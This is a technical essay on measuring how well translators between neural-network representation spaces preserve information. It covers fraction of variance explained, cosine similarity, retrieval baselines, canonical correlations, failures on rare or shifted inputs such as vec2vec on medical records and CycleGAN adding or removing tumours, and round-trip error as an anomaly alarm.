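The mean squared error is the average of ‖x̂ − x‖². Its size means little by itself, since doubling every vector in A would quadruple it. It can also be low simply because the vectors hardly differ from one another. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) translates encodings of Chinese characters between historical periods and uses four alignment losses. In the extreme case, an encoder that assigned the same vector to every character could bring all four losses to zero without distinguishing any of them.

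The fraction of variance explained corrects for this by dividing the error by the variance of the originals:

FVE = 1 − E‖x̂ − x‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean vector. A translator that returns the mean for every input scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0. The result depends on the test inputs as well as the translator. If the mean squared error is 0.1 on a varied collection with variance 1, the FVE is 0.90. If the error is still 0.1 on a collection of medical abstracts with variance 0.2, the FVE is 0.50.

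A few unusually long vectors can dominate both figures. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated a language model's activations into text and back. In early experiments with Gemma-3-27B, such vectors produced a small number of very large errors. They now scale every activation to length 1 before computing the error. This fixes the problem, but the FVE then doesn't test whether translating there and back preserves length.

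Squared error can also penalise harmless changes, just as a word-by-word comparison would penalise a sentence that came back from another language in different words but with the same meaning. In *Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples*, Tripathy, Kannala and Rahtu (2018) object that the usual round-trip loss for images measures only whether the pixels agree.

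Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. Its main weakness is the large mean that one model's vectors share. At the upper end of the range that Dar gives, 70% of a text embedding's length, a translator that returned the mean for every text would have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the correct vectors, and the vectors of two unrelated texts would have a similarity of about 0.7² = 0.49. Subtracting the mean first solves this but makes good translations look worse. If the translated vectors have the right mean and length, a centred similarity of 0.50 corresponds to an uncentred one of

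0.49 + 0.51 × 0.50 ≈ 0.75.

Different measures of translation error can disagree widely. Yang and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, fitted one-way converters between successive releases of TESSERA, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of a 10-metre square of land as 128 numbers. The output of their neural converter from version 1.1 to version 2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 to the real version 2 vectors. But the converter explained only 69% of the variance, and top-1 retrieval among 1,278 candidates succeeded 28% of the time.

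Top-1 retrieval can be too strict or too lenient. In Yang and Feng's experiment, retrieval failed for most squares, but a land-cover classifier trained on real version 2 vectors was nearly as accurate on converted vectors (0.917) as on real ones (0.937), probably because many squares of the same kind of land have nearly identical vectors. Retrieval can also succeed despite large losses. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, OLMo's retrieval was near-perfect even though its round trip was lossy. Picking one of 8,192 candidates takes only 13 bits of information, so a vector of several hundred numbers can change a great deal and still be nearest to its counterpart.

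If the network continues computing after the layer in question, the tester can also replace x with x̂ and measure the change in the network's output, as Chen and colleagues did with next-token loss. An average loss can stay the same while many predictions change, because some tokens become easier to predict and others harder, so the tester should also compare the output probabilities directly. A useful scale for the loss is

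share of loss recovered = (L_mean − L_returned) / (L_mean − L_original),

where L_mean is the loss when the mean vector replaces x, L_returned the loss with x̂, and L_original the normal loss.

This measure usefully ignores differences that the network never uses, but an unchanged output is weak evidence that the returned vector is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text description of an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edited text into a vector and substituted it for the original. Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same kind of substitution at the layer where earlier work had located the planning consistently produced "mouse". They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructed vector was imperfect.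 Whatever the reason, a vector meant to encode the wrong rhyme passed the test. Before relying on this measure, a tester should confirm that a deliberate change at the chosen layer and position affects the output.

### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless translator would get. The simplest useless translator returns the mean vector for every input. Its FVE and share of loss recovered are both 0, and its top-1 retrieval is at chance, but its cosine similarity can be high.

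To get a baseline for similarity, the tester compares each translated vector with the correct vector for a different input. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* reports experiments with a network that compresses human movements and has a separate input stage for each of two ways of describing a movement. When both stages received identical descriptions, the two codes for the same moment had an average cosine similarity between 0.22 and 0.48, depending on the training run. Codes from mismatched movements had a similarity of 0.015 to 0.019, so even 0.22 reflects real agreement. For text embeddings whose mean vector is 70% as long as the embeddings themselves, 0.48 would be no better than the score for unrelated texts.

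Testing an untrained encoder shows how much of the score comes from the fitting. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, so a flexible map fitted to many pairs can match random representations too. The motion researchers repeated their tests with untrained encoders, using one full description of each movement and one based mainly on joint rotations. They aligned the codes with either Procrustes or canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which rescales and rotates both spaces so that their most strongly correlated directions line up.

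| Alignment | Matched pairs used for fitting | Top-1 retrieval, trained | Top-1 retrieval, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 256 | 78% | 24% |
| Procrustes | 20,942 | 82% | 37% |
| CCA | 256 | 67% | 7% |
| CCA | 20,942 | 96% | 74% |

Chance was 0.02%, but untrained encoders with random weights reached 74% with the same method and the same pairs, so the 96% is not by itself strong evidence that the two trained codes contain the same learned features. The gap between trained and untrained encoders is much wider with 256 pairs.

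Two easier controls are also worth running. Shuffling the pairs before fitting should reduce retrieval accuracy to chance, as it did in these experiments. If it doesn't, information about the right answers is leaking into the test. The tester can also try retrieval using only a trivial property of the inputs. Clip length alone identified about 4.4% of motion clips, nearly 200 times the chance rate.

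### Why the round trip flatters a linear translation

In the earlier one-dimensional example, separately fitted maps multiplied each value by the squared correlation. The same happens with the women's heights and weights in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which have a correlation of 0.41. Predicting a tall woman's weight from her height, and then her height from that predicted weight, keeps only 17% of the difference between her height and the average.

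With vectors, the same thing happens separately along each of a set of specially chosen directions. Suppose the researcher subtracts the means and fits both maps by least squares, independently of each other. Then

M_F = C_yx C_xx⁻¹ and M_G = C_xy C_yy⁻¹,

where C_xx, C_yy and C_yx are now averages over the pairs instead of sums, and C_xy is the transpose of C_yx. The next step is to whiten each space, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and different coordinates are uncorrelated:

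x̃ = C_xx^(−1/2) x and ỹ = C_yy^(−1/2) y.

In these coordinates the outward map becomes

K = C_yy^(−1/2) C_yx C_xx^(−1/2),

and the return map becomes its transpose, Kᵀ. The singular value decomposition gives K = U R Vᵀ, where R is diagonal. Its entries ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the canonical correlations, which lie between 0 and 1, and the columns of V and U are the canonical directions in A and B. As *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) explains, the canonical correlations are also the regression coefficients that link the two whitened vectors. The round trip is then

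KᵀK = V R Uᵀ U R Vᵀ = V R² Vᵀ.

If x̃ has coordinate a along the i-th canonical direction, F predicts B's matching coordinate as ρᵢa, which leaves a fraction 1 − ρᵢ² of that coordinate's variance unexplained. The return translation multiplies by ρᵢ again and gives ρᵢ²a, so the round trip leaves a fraction (1 − ρᵢ²)² of the original coordinate's variance as error. With a correlation of 0.9, the outward translation leaves 19% unexplained and the round trip leaves (1 − 0.81)² = 3.6%.

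| Canonical correlation | Returned size of the coordinate | Unexplained after F | Unexplained after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 19% | 3.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 51% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The round trip therefore makes the translation look better than it is at every correlation between 0 and 1. For maps fitted in this way, the tester can correct for this by taking the square root of the unexplained fraction after the round trip, which gives the unexplained fraction after F. For example, if 1% of a direction's variance is unexplained after the round trip, 10% was unexplained after F. The correction doesn't work if the developer trained the maps jointly or computed G as the inverse of F.

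A direction in A that has no counterpart in B has a correlation of zero. The round trip returns every value along it as A's average, so the measured error includes the full loss. A direction that exists only in B does not affect the round trip from A.

The average of the squared canonical correlations is a common index of similarity between networks, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) discusses it as R²_CCA. When A has at least as many dimensions as B, this average equals the FVE of the outward translation in whitened coordinates. The average does not show which directions have low correlations.

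### How averages hide a lost distinction

In A's original coordinates, the round-trip FVE for separately fitted linear maps is

FVE = 1 − Σ wᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²)²,

where wᵢ is the share of A's variance that comes from the i-th canonical direction. Suppose one direction, u, holds 0.5% of the variance and has no counterpart in B, while every other direction returns perfectly. The FVE is 0.995. The cosine similarity between x and x̂ is typically about 0.997, even with the mean removed, and top-1 retrieval is probably perfect. But if a classifier depends only on u, it now gives every input the same score. A goal that depends only on u values every state equally.

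A share of 0.5% isn't even small for one direction. In a space with 768 dimensions, the average direction holds 0.13% of the variance.

Variance is also a poor guide to what a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify each input in two independent ways, one based on a simple linear feature and the other on a complicated nonlinear one. The network learned both tasks perfectly. In the layer just before its outputs, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%, although the network used them in the same way. A translator that lost only the complicated feature would still have an FVE of about 0.95, but one of the network's two outputs would be no better than guessing.

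Weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem, because many directions contain only noise. In this network, only two dimensions of the layer were relevant to the output. Lampinen and colleagues found that cosine similarity favoured the simple feature in much the same way.

A distinction that affects few inputs contributes even less. If a fraction p of the inputs differ from the rest by a distance d, the difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. An even split adds 0.25d², while a group of 1% of the inputs adds about 0.01d², so average error depends very little on rare inputs.

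Yang and Feng found that better average scores can come with worse decisions. They tested two converters at sites from a new group, one trained on the original sites and the other on other sites in the new group.

| | Converter from original sites | Converter from new group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.182 | 0.231 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.902 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy of the fixed classifier | 0.597 | 0.784 |
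| Average F1 score over the four classes | 0.646 | 0.767 |

The converter with the smaller error and higher similarity gave much worse classifications. Yang and Feng suggest that small shifts across a classifier's boundary may be the cause, but they did not test this. The evidence is limited because the test covered only four sites and one class made up 343 of the 509 points. Always guessing that class would give an accuracy of 0.674, higher than that converter's, so the F1 scores are worth checking too. F1 combines how many of a class's members the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. The converter with the smaller error still has clearly worse F1 scores.

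### The noise floor of a random translator

Some translators give a different result each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, sample the text that describes an activation, so the same activation can produce many descriptions. Let m(x) be the average returned vector over many trips from the same x, and let V(x) be the total variance of the returned vectors around that average. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* gives the expected error for such a trip, which in the notation used here is

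E‖x̂ − x‖² = ‖m(x) − x‖² + V(x).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise floor. Even if the average trip returns exactly to x, a single trip has an expected error of V(x).

Two independent trips per input are enough to separate the noise from the squared bias, because the expected squared distance between the two returned vectors is 2V(x). Suppose A's variance is 1, the mean squared error is 0.30, and the average squared distance between the two returned vectors is 0.40. The noise floor is then 0.20 and the squared bias is 0.10. A single trip has an FVE of 0.70. Averaging ten returned vectors per input would reduce the noise to 0.02 and raise the FVE to 0.88. To find which map adds the noise, the tester can fix one output of F and run G on it repeatedly.

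Subtracting the noise floor leaves only the bias, but a user who reads a single description is exposed to both bias and noise. The noise can also come from invented distinctions. Suppose F translates "bird" into "sparrow" half the time and "gull" the other half. Half of the round trips that start at "gull" in B then end at "sparrow". The average result lies midway between the two species, so half of the expected squared error is bias and half is variance, and subtracting the variance would make the fault look half as large.

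### Locating the lost distinctions

The tester can begin by computing the FVE along one direction at a time. For a direction u,

FVE_u = 1 − E[(u · (x̂ − x))²] / Var(u · x).

The most important directions are those that existing tools use, such as the weights of a linear classifier. The principal directions of A's data come next, including those with little variance. Canonical directions show what A and B share, but they can be unstable. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when the data matrix is ill-conditioned, which happens when some directions vary far less than others. Keeping only the first few components is one remedy and may be fine for a summary score, but it discards the weakly correlated directions, where losses are most likely. The tester should also estimate the correlations on held-out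 pairs, because the fitted correlations can all be 1 by chance when there are no more pairs than dimensions.

If the inputs have labels, the next step is to compute the error for each class and the distance between class averages before and after the trip. In the animal example, the average error might look acceptable even if the distance between the wolf and fox averages had fallen to zero. Yang and Feng recommend checking translated embeddings by region and by class. A table of correct and predicted classes is more informative than overall accuracy because it shows which classes the translator confuses. Tripathy and colleagues saw by eye that CycleGAN often drew buildings where the labels specified trees when it turned label maps into street photographs. Zhu and colleagues' labelling test would reveal such a pattern if its results were listed by class.

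Results for small groups need error bars that reflect how the inputs were collected. Yang and Feng compared a classifier's accuracy on converted and real vectors from 2021, resampling whole sites because nearby points are not independent. Accuracy was 0.783 on converted vectors and 0.867 on real ones, but with only four sites, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.222 to 0.037.

A probe tests a distinction more directly. The tester trains it on original vectors, freezes it, and compares its performance on the original and returned vectors of held-out inputs. If it does worse on the returned ones, the tester trains a new probe on returned vectors to find out whether the information is still there.

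| Frozen probe on returned vectors | New probe on returned vectors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The distinction survived |
| Fails | Works | The trip moved or shrank the distinction |
| Fails | Fails | The trip lost the distinction, or left it in a form this kind of probe cannot read |

The middle row occurs even with simple linear maps. At a canonical correlation of 0.5, a coordinate returns at a quarter of its original size. A frozen classifier that responds when the coordinate is more than one standard deviation above the mean would then respond only to inputs that were originally more than four standard deviations above it. Multiplying the returned coordinate by four would fully restore it. A high round-trip error therefore does not always mean that information is missing, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to reuse an old classifier unchanged.

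Labels and probes cover only the distinctions that somebody thought to test. To find others, the tester can look for pairs of inputs that A separates and the returned vectors do not, by ranking pairs from lowest to highest on the ratio

‖x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

and reading the inputs at the top of the list. Random pairs are a poor choice because they differ in too many ways. If the trip erases a direction with 0.5% of the variance, the average squared distance between random pairs falls by only 0.5%. Pairs that differ in one respect, such as "the patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever", are much more sensitive, and so are near neighbours in A. If the translator is random, the tester should also compare the distance between two inputs' returned vectors with the spread of repeated trips from one input. A difference smaller than that spread is hard to detect from a single trip.

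Once the tester has found a pair that the round trip merges, such as a wolf and a fox, the intermediate vectors show where the difference disappeared. If F's outputs for the two animals still differ, G lost the distinction. If they coincide, the tester runs both inputs through network B itself. If B's own vectors also coincide, B doesn't make the distinction, but if they differ, F lost it. This last comparison needs access to B but not a large set of matched pairs.

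### Starting from B to find invented distinctions

Running the same tests from B shows which of B's distinctions A does not determine. The tester compares F(G(y)) with y by direction, by class, with probes and with pairs. In the bird example, a probe trained to separate sparrows from gulls in B works on the original vectors but fails on the returned ones, because every gull comes back as a sparrow. A new probe trained on the returned vectors also fails.

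A failure here could mean either that F invents a species or that its output falls between species. To find out which, the tester applies the frozen species probe to F(x) for a range of birds from A. A least squares map sets any direction it cannot predict to its average value, so the scores cluster around the middle. An adversarially trained map tends to produce scores as decisive as those for real sparrows and gulls. This is because a discriminator can easily distinguish a vector halfway between the two species from B's real vectors, so training pushes F's output towards one species or the other. Decisive scores on a distinction that the trip from B loses therefore suggest that F invented it.

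## Testing rare and shifted inputs

A translator usually fails first on inputs unlike most of its training data, because such inputs contributed little or nothing to the training loss. In ridge regression, for example, suppose a feature has its own direction in A's space and moves the representation by one unit whenever it is present. Among 10,000 training inputs, a feature present in half of them has a total squared variation of 2,500 along its direction, while a feature present in 0.1% of them has about 10. With λ set to 10, the fit keeps 99.6% of the common feature's coefficient but only half of the rare one's. Plain least squares doesn't shrink the rare feature's coefficient, but estimates it from only ten examples. A neural network can fit all ten examples and still mistranslate new inputs that contain the feature.

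Language models have a similar problem when translating ordinary text. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examines translations of Galen's medical and philosophical Greek, and finds that a term's frequency in a large collection of ancient Greek strongly predicts whether the models fail. Translations of passages dense with rare terms often contained invented content. The models translate words rather than vectors, but the proposed explanation is the same, that there are too few training examples.

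Besides thin data, another possible cause is that one of the networks doesn't represent the feature at all. *Domain-specific language alignment of multimodal embeddings towards explainable predictions* (2026) aligned satellite embeddings with text embeddings and found that some concepts aligned hardly better than chance. It suggests that content missing from either space limits the alignment. But the satellite embeddings captured some of the badly aligned concepts well, so missing satellite content doesn't explain the poor alignment of those concepts.

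An average error can hide all of this. Suppose 99% of inputs have a normalised error of 0.02 (the squared error divided by the variance) and the other 1% have 0.9. The mean is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.029,

which gives an FVE of 0.97. If the translator had handled the rare inputs as well as the rest, the mean would have been 0.020. The median and the 95th percentile are both 0.02, exactly as they would be for a translator with no fault. A random test set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare ones.

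The cycle-consistency loss is also an average, so fixing the problem barely lowers it. Halving the rare group's error, from 0.9 to 0.45, improves the mean by no more than reducing the error on all other inputs from 0.02 to 0.0155. *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency* (2021) notes that the usual loss for images implicitly assumes that errors have the same spread at every pixel, an assumption that fails when there are outliers.

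### Choosing what to test

The tester should divide the test inputs into groups, or strata, before computing any errors. Someone who has already seen the errors can find a grouping that looks bad by chance, or merge a bad group into a larger one that hides it. Sensible ways to group inputs include by source, language, length, and whether they contain a feature that some existing tool relies on. For a medical search system, the groups might be rare diseases, negated findings, and records from a hospital that contributed no training data. It is also useful to group inputs by their distance from their nearest neighbours in the training set.

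For each stratum, the tester reports the number of inputs and the mean, median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile of the error, and reads the worst cases individually. Each stratum also needs its own retrieval and classification scores, because if its inputs are much alike, an error that would be harmless elsewhere can be larger than the differences between them.

Even within a stratum, a rare feature may account for only a small part of each vector. Contrast pairs isolate it. The tester writes two texts that differ only in that feature, such as "the patient takes miglustat" and "the patient takes eliglustat" (two drugs for the same rare disease), and runs both through A and B. With x₁ and x₂ as A's vectors and y₁ and y₂ as B's, the share of the difference that survives the outward translation is

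(F(x₁) − F(x₂)) · (y₁ − y₂) / ‖y₁ − y₂‖².

This score is 1 if F reproduces B's own difference exactly and 0 if F maps both texts to the same point. It is also 0 if F separates the texts in an unrelated direction, so the tester should check the length of F(x₁) − F(x₂) to tell these two cases apart. A tester without access to B can apply the same formula to the round trip, replacing F's outputs with the returned vectors and B's vectors with the originals. The same sentences with aspirin and ibuprofen serve as a control. If the common drugs score 0.9 and the rare ones 0.2, rarity is a likely explanation for the low score, and the sentence is not the cause.

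Contrast pairs only test features that somebody thought of. To find others, the tester can search for distinct inputs that F merges, by ranking pairs by the ratio of their distance after F to their distance before it. A pool of 8,192 inputs has about 34 million pairs, which is manageable. If F is a matrix, its singular value decomposition also gives the directions that F shrinks most, and the tester can look for real inputs that differ mainly along those. If F is a neural network, the tester can start from a real vector x and use gradient steps to move a second vector x′ away from x while keeping F(x′) close to F(x). The resulting vector may not correspond to any real input, so the tester then looks for real inputs near it.

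Some merged pairs will be harmless, such as two phrasings of the same sentence that B doesn't separate either.

### How many cases are enough

If a translator fails on a fraction p of a stratum, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. If there are no failures in 300 cases, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

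To use this bound, the tester has to define a failure in advance, for example a normalised error above 0.5 or the wrong nearest neighbour. The cases also have to be independent, because 300 records from ten patients provide much less evidence than one record from each of 300 patients.

The bound applies only to the population the cases came from. A random sample of 300 inputs contains about three from a stratum that makes up 1% of the population. If all three succeed, the failure rate within that stratum could still be as high as 63%. Finding 300 cases from that stratum by random sampling would take about 30,000 inputs. Sampling each stratum separately takes far fewer, and weighting the results by the strata's shares of the population gives an overall figure. If each of 20 strata has its own 95% limit, one limit will be wrong on average. Testing about 600 cases per stratum instead of 300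 gives 95% confidence that all 20 limits of 1% hold at once.

A low failure rate can still produce many failures in use. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 inputs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this formula to harmful outputs from language models. It estimates the risk of each test query, takes the fraction of queries whose risk is below some threshold, and raises that fraction to the power of the number of queries expected in use. Applied to 30% of a pool of 7,725 queries, this method predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. But both parts came from the same pool, so the experiment doesn't show that the forecast would be as accurate for different kinds of queries.

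Forecasts are less accurate when future inputs far outnumber test inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst risk among as many as 90,000 future queries. For 10,000 future queries, its better method had an average error of 2.15 on a logarithmic scale with 100 test queries and 1.29 with 1,000. Even the smaller error means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of more than three, so translation errors extrapolated this way are best treated as rough estimates.

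### From Wikipedia to tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on shifted inputs by taking translators trained on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, and applying them unchanged to 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records. The table gives the results for two of the 20 translation directions. Random guessing would give a mean rank of about 400 for tweets and 4,096 for the other two collections.

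| Translation | Test texts | Cosine similarity | Top-1 retrieval | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gtr to e5 | Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| gtr to e5 | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.53 | 13.38 |
| gtr to e5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,413.80 |
| e5 to gte | Natural Questions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| e5 to gte | Tweets | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| e5 to gte | Medical records | 0.87 | 0.60 | 32.59 |
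| e5 to gte, untranslated | Medical records | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Vec2vec's results on tweets mostly support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that it is robust to inputs far from its training data, but its results on medical records do not. On tweets, 19 of the 20 translation directions had a top-1 score of at least 0.80, although finding one tweet among 800 is easier than finding one record among 8,192. On medical records, the best top-1 score in the 14 directions between models built on different architectures was 0.60, and half the scores were 0.12 or lower. From gtr to e5, the translator picked out the right record only 1% of the time, even though the cosine similarity was almost the same as on Natural Questions.

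Cosine similarity barely changed, probably because medical records resemble one another. The optimal transport baseline for translating from gtr to e5 had an even higher cosine similarity on the records, 0.93, but its top-1 score was 0.00.

The resemblance between records also makes retrieval harder for any translator, so the fall in top-1 retrieval doesn't by itself show that vec2vec got worse. The last row of the table provides a control. Because e5 and gte are related models, e5's untranslated vectors already found the right record among gte's 98% of the time. Translation lowered this to 60%, while raising the cosine similarity from 0.69 to 0.87. The records were equally alike in both tests, so the translator itself lost distinctions that e5's vectors had contained.

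There is no such control for gtr to e5, because untranslated gtr vectors have a top-1 score of 0.00 in e5's space. But other results suggest that the translator causes most of the failure there too. The e5 space separates the records well enough that untranslated gte vectors match the right one 98% of the time. And gtr's vectors contain enough information to identify 51% of the records after translation into granite's space. If both networks distinguish at least half of the records, a good translator between them should score far above the observed 1%.

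Translation can also lose information that a retrieval test doesn't detect. Jha and colleagues compared each record's vector with the target model's embeddings of disease descriptions, and counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions was correct. Vectors translated from stella to gte found the right record every time, but succeeded on the disease test in 90% of cases, compared with 98% for untranslated vectors. From e5 to gte, the disease scores were 47% for translated vectors and 66% for untranslated ones. Translation lowered the disease scores in all six directions between the related models (gte, e5 and stella), but raised all six scores on an equivalent test of tweet topics. Jha and colleagues point out that vec2vec preserved "alveolar periostitis", a term absent from its training data, but a single success is weaker evidence than these averages.

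These are all one-way measures, and a user without matched pairs could have checked only the round trip. If F had merged records, the returned vectors would have been worse at retrieving the original gtr vectors. But if F had put each record in the wrong place while keeping the records apart, G could still have returned them all correctly. The published results don't include round-trip errors for the records, so they don't show which of these happened. They also don't show whether simpler translators do better, since Dar tested mini-vec2vec only on held-out texts from Natural Questions.

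### Tumours added and removed

A shift between the two training collections can harm translation more than a shift at test time. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this with CycleGAN and two types of brain scan, Flair and T1. They kept the Flair training set half healthy and half with tumours, and varied the share of tumours in the T1 set from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They translated 300 new Flair slices into T1 and used a separate classifier to look for tumours in the output.

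As the share of T1 training scans with tumours rose, the classifier found more tumours in the translated scans, whether or not the patient had one. A CycleGAN trained with only healthy T1 scans removed tumours, and one trained with only diseased scans added them. The individual percentages are unreliable because the classifier was 80% accurate and only one model was trained per setting. However, the trend across the 11 models is clear, and the added and missing tumours are visible in the images.

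The adversarial loss rewards this behaviour. Let p be the share of tumours in the source scans and q the share in the target scans. If F erases a fraction e of the tumours and adds tumours to a fraction h of the healthy scans, then the translated collection matches the target collection only if

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)h = q.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, at least 60% of the healthy scans must gain a tumour. When a condition is rare, even a small mismatch can have a large effect. If 1% of source scans and 2% of target scans have a tumour, F must invent at least half of the tumours in the translated scans to match the target perfectly. With the shares reversed, it must erase at least half of the real ones. In practice, a discriminator may not detect a difference of one percentage point, so F might not learn to invent or erase that many. Even when the shares are equal, F can erase tumours from some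 scans and add them to the same number of others.

The cycle-consistency loss should discourage F from erasing tumours, since G has to restore them. Cohen and colleagues note that F can hide the information G needs in the translated image, so the loss doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The loss also penalizes errors in small features only slightly. If a tumour covers 1% of an image and removing it changes those pixels by half the brightness range, the average absolute error rises by only 0.005 of that range.

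Cohen and colleagues also trained two kinds of model on matched pairs. The one that only minimised pixel error showed the least bias. It still failed on tumours when its training data contained none. It could translate healthy scans after training only on diseased ones, probably because a diseased scan also contains healthy tissue. Matched pairs therefore help with mismatched proportions but can't make up for a missing category. Mismatched data causes the same problem for embeddings. If a user trains an adversarial translator on medical records in one space and general text in the other, F can lower its loss by making the records look like general text.

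*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, recommends adding a separate reconstruction loss on regions that experts have marked, so that a small tumour counts for more in training. Later studies have also started to score these regions separately, with mixed success. *Revolutionizing Brain Tumor Imaging* (2025) used CycleGAN to generate maps of the brain's white matter from ordinary scans, and found that the maps were better for healthy cases than for tumour cases. In the tumour cases, the tumour region scored higher than the rest of the brain, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model captures tumours well. The higher score may partly reflect the size of the region, if the scoring included the blank area around it.

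*Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (2026) scores the smallest rectangle around each tumour only if the rectangle is larger than 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves out the small tumours that a translator is most likely to lose. *VS-DDPM* (2026) replaces a missing scan with a synthetic one and measures how well a program can then outline the tumour. The program's outline overlapped with the correct one 4.5% less than it did with a full set of real scans. This is a useful test of the whole system, but the program presumably still had the patient's remaining real scans, so it could have found a tumour that was missing from the synthetic one.

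### Round-trip error as an alarm

The round-trip error can flag unfamiliar inputs only if F and G do worse on anything unlike their training data. Engineers have long detected anomalies similarly with autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. A round trip from A is similar, with B's space in place of the compressed numbers.

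Training reduces an autoencoder's error on familiar inputs, but as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains, nothing in training forces the error to be high on other inputs. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder can have zero error on inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. A linear autoencoder with a middle layer of d numbers exactly reproduces every vector in a d-dimensional flat subspace, and that subspace extends forever.

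The problem can be worse for translators. If G is the exact inverse of F, the round trip reconstructs even random noise perfectly, so the check never flags an input. If F and G are linear maps fitted separately, they reconstruct an unfamiliar input well when it differs from the training data mainly along directions that A and B share.

Nonlinear networks can also reconstruct inputs unlike their training data with low error. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s to two numbers each, then searched the space of those numbers for a point far from the real digits that still had a low error. The image at that point resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022,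 while the lowest error on real digits was 1.61.

Bouman and Heskes searched for these images, so their results show that such blind spots exist but not how often ordinary inputs fall into them. The blind spots didn't appear in every run, and in some runs they came and went between passes through the training data. An alarm that worked for one trained translator therefore may not work for a retrained one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each network for blind spots before relying on it, using gradient-based optimisation when the middle layer is too large to search point by point.

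On ordinary unfamiliar inputs, there is some evidence that round trips work as an alarm, particularly when repeated. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, studied networks that sharpen blurred images or enlarge small ones. Here F is the network and G is a known formula that blurs or shrinks the result again. They repeated the round trip several times and measured how much the image changed at each step. If F's original error is ε, and one further trip can stretch the distance between two nearby images by at most a factor L, then the change at step n is at most

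Lⁿ⁻¹ (L + 1) ‖ε‖.

This holds if F recovers the right image whenever it receives a clean blurred one. A small classifier, trained to separate clean images from ones with added noise, took as input the first round-trip error and the estimates from an exponential curve fitted to the changes.

| Deblurring test | First round-trip error only | Repeated round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the kind used in training, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.85 |
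| Noise of the kind used in training, AUC | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| A new kind of noise, accuracy | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| A new kind of noise, AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Half of the images in each test were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The first round-trip error alone did only a little better. On the new kind of noise, it ranked every noisy image above every clean one (AUC 1.00), but its accuracy was only 0.64 because the threshold learned from the old noise was in the wrong place. An alarm threshold set on one kind of unfamiliar input may have the same problem with the next kind.

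Repeated trips also helped detect unfamiliar subjects. With a network for enlarging anime pictures, the classifier identified microscope images as unfamiliar with an accuracy of 0.97 and human faces with 0.89. The corresponding accuracy was 0.74 for the network specialised in microscope images and 0.81 for the one specialised in faces. These results may not carry over fully to translators between representations, because a trained G, unlike a fixed formula, can learn to compensate for F's mistakes.

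Huang and colleagues warn that their method may miss realistic invented details. *HalluGen* (2025) constructs such cases by altering a restored image in ways that the measuring process can't detect, while keeping the image realistic. Measuring the altered image still gives a result that agrees with the original data, so a check that starts from the measurement passes it.

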